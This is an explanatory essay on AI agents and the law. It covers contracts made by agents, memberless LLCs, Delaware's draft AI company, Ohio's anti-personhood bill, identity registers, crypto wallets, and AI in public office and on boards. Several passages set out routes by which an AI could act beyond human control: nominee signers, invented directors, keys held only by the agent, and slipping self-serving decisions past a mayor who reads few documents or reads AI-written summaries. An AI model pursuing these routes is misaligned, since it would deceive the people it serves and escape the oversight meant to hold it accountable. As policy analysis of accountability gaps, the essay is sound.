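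Suppose a baker tells her AI agent to order her usual 20 sacks of flour at $30 each. The agent misreads a note about Christmas and orders 200, and the mill's software accepts immediately. Under section 14, this forms a $6,000 contract, although the baker meant to spend $600. She will struggle to get out of the contract by showing that the agent ignored her instructions, because the mill had no way of knowing them.

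She would have a better case if the mistake had been obvious. Under the Model Law, the mill could not rely on the order if the baker could not reasonably have expected it and the mill knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. An order for 200 sacks before Christmas looks normal, but an order for 20,000 would not if the shop had bought 20 a month for two years. In many places, ordinary contract rules on mistake lead to similar results. The US Act's rule on errors mainly helps an individual who presses the wrong key while dealing with someone else's software, not a person whose own agent went wrong.

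These tests depend on what the other side knew, which is a problem when the other side is also a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal decided such a case in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated systems to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades. The court considered what the programmer of the software that profited knew and intended, decided that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract. This approach would be harder to apply to the baker's order. A programmer who writes a fixed trading rule has some idea of what it will do, but the developer of a general-purpose AI agent may never have considered orders for flour.

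### Could a company be left with no owner?

An AI that can only make contracts for others might do better with a company of its own. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could get something close to legal personhood without any change in the law. He used the limited liability company (LLC), a US form of company whose owners, called members, can arrange most of its affairs in a private operating agreement. His method, as he later set it out, has roughly four steps:

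1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, and any money it needs, to the company.
4. The person withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

If this works, the company is still a legal person that can hold property and make contracts, while the AI makes the company's decisions. The company would have no owner, so the AI would not own it.

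Bayern's first premise is that an LLC is a legal person separate from its members, which nobody disputes. His second is that an operating agreement can hand the company's decisions to software. The uniform LLC act that many states have adopted defines a manager as a "person", so software can't be one. Bayern's design avoids this problem by not appointing the software to any position. The agreement commits the company to follow the software's output, as an investment fund might commit itself to follow an index. The second premise has probably become stronger since 2014. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that several states have passed laws recognising businesses governed through blockchain-based software.

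The third premise, that an LLC can survive without members, is the weakest. Under the 2006 version of the uniform act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change. Because the 90-day rule isn't on that list, Bayern infers that the agreement can override it.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, rejected the theory in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), and the act itself gives some reason to doubt it. The act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what remains of the agreement once every member has left. The 90-day period also seems meant to give a dead owner's heirs time to find a replacement, so a judge might well refuse to read it as permission for a company that nobody will ever own.

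Bayern's fallback is to make two LLCs each other's only member. Each company then has a member, so the 90-day rule never applies, but no human owns either one. A court would have to look past the statute's wording to undo this.

His last premise is that everyone else will treat the company as an ordinary one. But the company would still need someone to accept legal papers, and a bank would ask who the humans behind it are before opening an account. Lawmakers could also close the loophole. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, doubted that they would. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he accepted that companies without human controllers were possible and thought them dangerous, but argued that competition for incorporation fees would stop states from keeping them out.

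A 2023 essay in *Science* took a position close to Bayern's. John Nay, who co-wrote it, now runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI legal services. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) summarises the essay as claiming that nothing in several states' laws "clearly prevents" an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. This is weaker than claiming that the law allows it, and no court appears to have decided the question.

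Even if Bayern is right, the method needs a human to form the company, fund it and then give up all claim to it. Few people have a reason to do that. An AI would have to pay someone, or find a person who wanted it to be free.

### Who was behind Manfred's company?

ClawBank says that in May 2026 its AI agent, Manfred, formed a company in Ohio and obtained an employer identification number, the tax number that US businesses use. Even if ClawBank's claim about its own product is true, it doesn't show that the Ohio company had no human behind it.

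The US tax authority requires each applicant for such a number to name a "responsible party", roughly the person who ultimately controls the business. Unless the applicant is a government body, that party must be a natural person with their own taxpayer number. If Manfred's application followed the rules, it named a human. Tax filings are confidential, so outsiders can't look up who it was. Ohio's public formation papers show who signed them and who accepts legal documents for the company, but they don't have to list its owners.

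Manfred may have filled in and sent every form, but a paralegal who does the same for a client doesn't become the client's business partner. An electronic signature that an agent attaches for its user would normally count as the user's. On the evidence so far, ClawBank's case resembles Meow's bank accounts, where software does the paperwork and a person supplies the identity.

An AI can run much of a business without any such filing. Quinn describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the shop's stock, sets its prices, hires employees and writes monthly updates for its blog.

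### What Delaware's draft would create

Delaware is the legal home of more than two million companies, including about two-thirds of the Fortune 500. A subcommittee of its AI commission worked on a law for companies run by AI agents. A public draft dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

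Under the draft, the rights belong to the company, the AIC, which can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The AI agent is the company's manager and counts as a "person" only in that role. It could not start a lawsuit for the company, because only the company's owner may do that. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* instead describes the agent itself as having a type of legal personhood.

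The AIC would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state can exempt approved businesses from some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24 months of registering, so only companies that registered in the first six months could use the full 24. The law would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

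#### Where humans come in

Each AIC must have exactly one owner, called its member. The chapter on AICs would let an individual be the member, but only a business organised in Delaware can apply to the sandbox, so during the trial every member would be a company or similar body.

The member has to name a human representative, whom the draft defines as "a living human being". The application also needs a human point of contact, and the firm that accepts the AIC's legal papers must have a human at its office during business hours. None of these people has to approve what the agent does. The representative mainly acts for the member and receives notices.

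The member has more power. It can replace the agent, and it must swear that it is technically able to shut the agent down. If the AIC loses its agent, the member has to run the company itself until it appoints another, which it must do within 30 days.

The draft also blocks Bayern's method within this type of company. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement can't change that. One AIC can't be the member of another, so two AICs can't own each other. But an ordinary Delaware LLC could still be the member, and the draft doesn't require a human to own that LLC. If a memberless LLC is possible at all, it might be able to apply, and the committee that approves applicants would have to notice that it had no members.

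#### What an AIC could do, and with whom

Under the June draft, an AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except the business of banking. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering financial services, but the subcommittee has named financial technology as one of the fields it hopes to attract. Spotlight Delaware asked the main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AI company could run a small nuclear power plant. He replied "fair enough", but said he didn't believe a company would do this in the real world.

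During the trial, an AIC could test its services only with other organisations. Before dealing with one, it would have to disclose who its member is, that a liability shield applies, that Delaware doesn't endorse the test and when the test will end. The agent would also have to record each of its actions. Delaware Public Media reports that a lawyer would review these logs, and *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes limits encoded in the agent before it starts work. The June draft contains neither the lawyer's review nor the encoded limits, so they may come from a later version or from plans for the sandbox's rules.

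### Who pays when an AIC does harm?

The member would normally not have to pay the AIC's debts. It would lose part of this protection if the AIC did not have enough capital. Even with enough capital, the member could be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft counts a violation as willful even if the person only "should have known" that the law prohibited the conduct. The member would also be liable if it let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

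It is uncertain how well the shield would work. Suppose an AIC has $120,000 in assets and no debts, and the state has set its minimum capital at $50,000. Its agent then breaks a contract, and the AIC owes a supplier $500,000. To count as adequately capitalised, the AIC must have assets worth more than its debts plus the minimum, which total $550,000, so it is $430,000 short.

Another part of the draft requires the member to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this duty would let the supplier make the member cover the shortfall, leaving the member little protection from the AIC's debts. The draft also says that a member isn't liable for those debts merely because it is a member, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, notes that the company-law scholar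 Ann Lipton has questioned whether such a company would provide the intended protection.

Even if the member had to pay, its owners might not, since the member has limited liability too. Applicants must show that they are adequately capitalised themselves, but the draft doesn't require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company.

Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, and both are hard to prove for software. The draft presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts and that it knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, which covers a great deal for a model trained on a large part of the internet. These presumptions would help a victim win a case against the AIC, but the victim still couldn't collect more than the AIC and its member have.

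Fasken sets out a broader objection, that money isn't the only thing that keeps companies honest. Directors and managers, unlike an AI agent, can lose their jobs or reputations or go to prison. The people behind the member could still face punishment if they were involved in a crime. But a company owner who sets an agent running, adds enough capital and then mostly ignores it would have less to fear than the manager of an ordinary firm.

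### The case for the AIC, and Congress's questions

Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez, argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says. In their view, a recognised company gives victims a defendant with money, while a ban would push the same activity offshore or onto anonymous systems. The argument has some force for agents that would otherwise have no owner to sue, but it is less convincing for agents that already belong to a person or company, because victims can already sue that owner. An operator who wanted to hide would also have little reason to apply to a state committee, name a contact and keep records.

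Critics therefore doubt that anyone needs the new form. The law professor David Hoffman, quoted by WHYY, called it "a solution in search of a problem". TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* cites another law professor, Andrew Baker, who expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason. But Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject, given how many businesses form there.

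Delaware also has money at stake. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year in tax, so it would take 20,000 AICs to add 1% to that $2 billion. A small trial won't attract that many, but a permanent law might. Patibanda-Sanchez would also chair the committee that admits companies to the trial and appoint two of its ten voting members. Much of what applicants submit would be exempt from public records requests, and nobody could appeal the committee's admission decisions.

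James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer was concerned that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He also said hidden interests might be shaping the rules to keep out competitors. WHYY reports that Comer set a 9 November deadline for documents going back to January 2025, including AI chatbot conversation logs. Meyer questioned why a Kentucky congressman was writing to him days before an election, and said the state would wait for the political tension to ease.

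The proposal was still a draft in late November. Delaware Public Media reported in October that the full AI commission had questions and had not yet sent it to the governor or the legislature, which returns in January 2027. It would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber to pass. Comer's inquiry may not last as long, because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). His successor could continue the inquiry or drop it.

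### What laws against AI personhood stop

Other states have moved in the opposite direction.

| State | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Bars granting personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Leaves AI out of the legal definition of a person |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | Law, by one count | Leaves AI out of the legal definition of a person |
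| Ohio | House Bill 469, introduced in the 2025–2026 session | Bars personhood, ownership of property and management posts |

The first three laws deny personhood to AI, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment. They stop a court or agency in those states from treating an AI as the owner of a house or a party to a contract. No state treated AI that way before, so the laws mainly prevent a future change.

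Laws denying AI legal personhood have little effect on the arrangements in this section. If an AI agent orders flour for a bakery in Idaho, the bakery is the party to the contract, so it doesn't matter that the agent isn't a person. Bayern's theory doesn't need AI personhood either, because the LLC is already a legal person. A Delaware AIC doing business in Utah could make the same argument. A Utah court might suspect that the company was just an AI under another name, but the law's wording covers AI, not companies that use it.

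The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further. As introduced, it would bar an AI from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI generated or managed would legally belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Appointing an AI as a company's manager, or to a similar role, would have no legal effect. The AI's owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused, and calling the system "aligned" would not by itself excuse them. Victims could also pursue a parent company that had deliberately given its AI subsidiary too little money. The bill lapses if it doesn't become law before the legislative session ends.

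If the bill passed, Manfred could not be the manager of an Ohio company. But a person could take the post and approve everything Manfred proposed. The bill does require owners to supervise AI systems that could affect people or property, so this person might be negligent. That would help a victim sue after something went wrong, but a registry clerk would have no reason to reject the company's paperwork.

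### Can a register show who is behind a company?

A government could look for such arrangements by asking every company which humans own and control it. The United States briefly tried this. From January 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau. Beneficial owners were the people who owned at least 25% of a company or had substantial control over it.

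In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners to the federal ownership register. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they can leave out owners who are American.

Even without the exemption, the register would not have been much of a barrier to an AI, because companies reported their own ownership information. Someone who lent their name to an AI could have reported themselves as the owner, and this would have been formally true. But the exemption cost investigators records that might have led them to that person, or shown that one person was the nominal owner of 40 companies.

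Banks now matter more as a result, since they still have to identify the people behind a company that applies for an account. A company that uses only cryptocurrency may never face that check.

The AIC's public certificate would have to name its member, whereas an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate doesn't have to name any owner. But the named member could itself be an LLC, and then a supplier who looked up the certificate would learn only the name of another company.

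The United Kingdom has instead tightened its identity checks. Since 18 November 2025, new company directors have had to verify their identity with Companies House, the national register, and existing directors had to do so over the next year. The people who ultimately control a company, usually anyone with more than a quarter of its shares or votes, must verify too. Both groups can verify online with photo ID, through an authorised firm or, in some cases, at a post office. Before this, Companies House largely accepted the names that people typed in, including obviously invented ones.

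An AI could still get a UK company by recruiting a director, who would pass the check honestly. Verification gives each person a code that they can use for every company they're involved with. The code does link those companies on the register, so a 22-year-old who directs 60 unrelated businesses should attract attention.

The 25% threshold leaves another gap, because five people who each own 20% of a company's shares and votes don't have to register as controlling it on that basis. An AI that recruited all five would depend on more helpers, any of whom might reveal the arrangement.

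### Control without ownership

An AI can skip all of this for cryptocurrency that it holds itself. A bank must accept that the right person is asking before it moves money from an account, while a blockchain network checks only whether the request carries a valid signature from the wallet's secret key. If an AI agent has the only copy of that key, it decides where the money goes, even though no law recognises it as the owner.

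The money may still have a legal owner. If a principal funded the wallet, the money normally belongs to the principal, and stolen money still belongs to the victim. Ohio's bill would give an agent's earnings to the person responsible for the agent. But a court that awarded the funds to that person could not move them without the wallet's key. A court can threaten to imprison a human who refuses to hand over a key, but it has no similar way to pressure software.

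An agent with $100,000 in its wallet could rent computing at $2,000 a month for just over four years, if it found a supplier that took cryptocurrency and didn't ask for ID. It would not need an enforceable contract, because by paying one month at a time it would lose only $2,000 if the supplier took the money and disappeared.

The agent's control still depends on other people. The agent has to run on somebody's computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy the key. Some processors can hide a key even from the machine's owner, but the owner can still unplug the machine. To avoid big swings in value, an agent might hold stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady price, usually one dollar. The largest issuers can freeze stablecoins in a particular wallet, and have done so at the request of police.

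Many valuable things also can't be held this way. Land belongs to whoever the law recognises as its owner, and much the same is true of company shares and patents. An agent could pay someone to buy a warehouse and promise to let the agent use it. If that person then sold the warehouse and kept the money, the agent would have no standing to sue.

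## Can an AI hold office?

In the United States and the United Kingdom, only human beings who meet conditions such as age and citizenship can hold elected office. People have put AI systems forward for office in Wyoming, England and Albania, but each time the legal powers stayed with humans. An AI would have a better chance of exercising an office through the person who holds it, and an identity check can't detect that.

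### Why a perfect forgery would not be enough

A candidate usually has to satisfy several rules, and an AI would fail all of them.

| Rule | Example | What an AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Members of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25 | A date of birth |
| Citizenship | They must also have been US citizens for seven years | A nationality |
| Voter registration | Candidates in Wyoming must be qualified electors | The right to vote |
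| Nomination papers | Candidates for the UK Parliament need ten local voters' signatures and must sign a consent before a witness | A signature that binds it |
| Oath | UK MPs must swear or affirm allegiance before they can vote in the Commons | The legal capacity to take an oath |

A good forgery may get an applicant past a bank's identity check, but it can't make anyone eligible for office, because eligibility depends on the facts. If a 20-year-old won a House seat with a flawless fake passport, she would still be 20, and the House could refuse to seat her when it found out. An AI that hid its ineligibility with a forged birth certificate would likewise remain ineligible.

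Voters can't waive eligibility rules for office. In 1961 Tony Benn won a parliamentary by-election in Bristol by about 13,000 votes, although he had inherited a peerage that barred him from the House of Commons. An election court gave the seat to the candidate he had beaten.

### The mayoral candidate who promised to obey a chatbot

In 2024 Victor Miller, a library employee, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot govern the city. He called it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen, and said he would be its "meat avatar", as Thier (2024) reported for Fortune.

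According to ABC News' *Political newcomers seek to beat U.S. House, Senate incumbents in Wyoming*, Secretary of State Chuck Gray doubted that an AI could legally run. That July, the county clerk, Lee (2024), wrote in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* that the chatbot VIC was not a registered voter and so could not be a candidate. Miller was registered and had applied in person, so his name went on the ballot. Lee also refused to list him as VIC. Wyoming may print the name a candidate is generally known by, but Miller wasn't generally known as VIC and had told reporters that he and the chatbot were separate.

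Miller received 327 of the 11,036 votes, about 3%. He came fourth of six in the primary, and only the top two advanced to the November election, according to Nover's *The AI who lost an election*.

Accounts differ on what VIC would have done in office. NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election* says the bot would have signed or vetoed legislation, while StateScoop says Miller would have signed the paperwork to make the bot's policies official. Miller would have been the mayor, so only the second arrangement could have been lawful, and he could have stopped following the chatbot at any time.

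The chatbot's supplier also had some power, since OpenAI shut down Miller's account, as Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball* notes. A mayor who relied on a commercial AI model could suddenly lose access to it, or get different advice after an update.

### AI Steve's 179 votes

Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for the UK Parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 under the name AI Steve. NDTV reports that his AI avatar could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once, and that he wanted it to give constituents round-the-clock access. Endacott didn't hide his role, and *Election Q&A with Steve AI* (Booker-Lewis, 2024) introduced him to local readers as "Steve Endacott aka Steve AI".

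British officials allowed the unusual name. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* officially lists "AI, Steve" last of eight candidates, with 179 votes, or 0.3%, short of the more than 5% needed to keep a deposit.

Endacott was the candidate standing under the name AI Steve, and in law he would have become the MP if AI Steve had won. The election watchdog issued a clarification about the candidacy before the vote. Endacott had run for a council seat as a Conservative in 2022 and received 487 votes. Who Can I Vote For?'s *AI Steve* lists that result under the AI's name.

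### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government gave an AI a title without asking voters. Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. It had handled 972,000 interactions by September, according to a government profile that JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported his claim that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption".

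Two presidential decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister called Diella. Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these provisions, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial post without a constitutional basis.

The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It found that Diella was an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën*. It also found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the eligibility rules for office therefore don't apply to Diella.

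The court rejected the challenge without deciding whether a government may call software a minister. It held that it could not review the decrees because they were addressed only to the prime minister and so were not general rules. It also held that the MPs lacked standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state institutions. The decrees remain in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

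#### Who answers for Diella?

Opposition politicians had asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Rama said Diella would process data quickly but would not make final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

The court answered that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*. If an official rejects a builder's bid because Diella rated it poorly, the official must answer for the rejection. But the builder may never learn that Diella was involved. In von Rechenberg's *Warum Albaniens virtuelle Ministerin mehr Schein als Sein ist*, an IT expert in Tirana says he has heard practically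 nothing of Diella since its launch, and that there is no transparency about how it was trained or which data it used.

Prosecutors accused the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders, and both women were placed under house arrest. *OCCRP*, an Albanian summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, said that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development and that no court had convicted anyone.

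The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing for €1 million. She says she agreed to appear as the e-Albania assistant but not as a minister. In early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

By November 2026, Rama was describing a smaller role for Diella. *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that it would manage a virtual file on each business, so bidders would no longer have to gather documents. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, AI would support every stage of the new purchasing system, but humans would still make the decisions.

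### Can an AI sit on a company board?

Delaware's general corporation law requires every director to be a natural person. The state's proposed AI company, which would have an AI manager, would be a separate kind of business. Ohio's pending bill against AI personhood would also bar AI systems from serving as officers or directors (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

UK law requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person aged 16 or over. The other directors can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but a decade later ministers had not brought the ban into force. An AI can't be a director itself because it is neither a natural nor a legal person, but a company that an AI runs could perhaps serve as a director alongside a human.

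Some firms have announced AI board members anyway. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that assessed biotechnology companies. Its managing partner later explained that VITAL was legally only an observer, but that the board had agreed not to invest without the program's support. This gave VITAL something like a veto, but only for as long as the human directors kept to their agreement.

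In 2024, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a board observer. It could analyse data and offer advice during meetings, but it had no vote. People chose the system and decided how much influence to give it.

### An office-holder who follows an AI's advice

A mayor who does whatever a chatbot recommends is a real person who is eligible for the job and attends meetings, so identity checks would find nothing wrong. If she is open about following the chatbot, as Miller was, voters can decide whether they object.

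If a politician uses an AI and keeps it quiet, her colleagues may not notice. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a proposal to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted it without changing a word, and the 36-member council passed it unanimously. He kept ChatGPT's role secret until the proposal had become law. He had chosen the subject and could have rewritten the text, so he was using the AI rather than acting for it, but the other councillors could not tell how much of the work was his.

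Public records laws sometimes reveal that an official has used a chatbot. In 2025 New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. A request like this works only if somebody makes it and the government has kept the records. If an official uses a chatbot on her own phone, the government may have no record of it.

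Company directors also have legal reasons not to follow an AI blindly. UK directors must exercise independent judgment, so a director who approved every recommendation without thinking could breach that duty. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with care, but the rule refers to officers, employees and other persons, and software is none of these. These rules matter mostly after something has gone wrong and a shareholder or liquidator investigates.

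UK law also recognises shadow directors, people whose instructions the official directors usually follow. A court could treat a person who secretly steered a board through an AI as a shadow director. An AI acting for nobody would not qualify, because a shadow director must be a person.

### An office-holder who does not exist

An AI could instead appoint an invented person to a company's board, generate a face for video meetings and answer emails in that person's name, much as North Korean workers hold remote jobs under borrowed identities. No AI is known to have done this by itself.

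In the UK, the Companies House identity check for new directors should now catch an invented person unless the AI has a forgery good enough to pass. Delaware corporations must name their directors in an annual report, but the state doesn't check the directors' identities. An invented director there might go unnoticed until a bank asked for identification or a lawyer wanted to question them in person.

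The company might still be bound by what its imaginary director had agreed to. Under UK law, what a person does as a director remains valid even if their appointment is later found to be defective. This protects a supplier who signed a contract in good faith. A court would have to decide whether the rule still applied if the person had never existed. If it didn't, the court might still hold the company to the contract because the company had let the supplier believe the director was real.

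A fictitious person could more easily become a candidate for Parliament than an MP. At the 2024 election, UK officials generally accepted nomination papers without checking whether the statements in them were true. Ten voters could have signed for someone they had never met, although a false statement on the papers is a crime. Journalists and opponents would then have had a few weeks before the vote to notice that nobody had seen the candidate.

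They do look, but they can get it wrong. After that election, social media users suspected that Mark Matlock, a Reform UK candidate in south London, was an AI creation, because his campaign photo looked artificial and he had missed the count. He was a real man who had been ill with pneumonia.

An invented candidate who won would soon be exposed, because new MPs take the oath in the Commons chamber. An actor could take the oath instead, but he would have to keep playing the part at every vote and constituency meeting, in front of people who would quickly learn his face.

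### Does it matter who signs?

If a person signs everything an AI gives them, barring AIs from office changes little except the name on the document. The AI still chooses the policy or the supplier. A bar may even make the AI's influence harder to see, because an AI that can't be named as a director has to work through someone who can.

But the person who signs can refuse, resign or go to the police. They may also face punishment for not paying attention. In 2011 an Australian court found that directors of the property group Centro had broken the law by approving accounts that wrongly classified more than a billion dollars of short-term debt. They had relied on staff and auditors, but the court said they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. But the penalties were light. The court fined the former chief executive A$30,000 and banned the former finance chief for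 two years from managing companies, but it did not fine or ban the non-executive directors.

Even an inattentive signer creates some risk for the AI. Suppose a mayor receives 60 documents a day and properly reads three, chosen at random. If an AI slips in a decision that serves its own ends, she has a 5% chance of reading it. If it does this 20 times, the chance that she reads at least one is about 64%. The AI could probably get a single bad contract past her, but it would struggle to run the city for its own benefit for a year. She would be much less likely to notice such decisions if she read only summaries that the AI had written.

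The human's power to refuse also depends on how easily the AI can replace them. A nominee director who is paid $200 a month and starts asking questions may be replaced the same day if the AI can get the owner to appoint someone else. But the AI can't dismiss a mayor who stops following its advice. She keeps the office, the staff and the legal powers, and the AI has to win her back or wait for the next election. Requiring a human therefore constrains an AI much more in public office than in a small private company, where the human may be paid only to sign documents.
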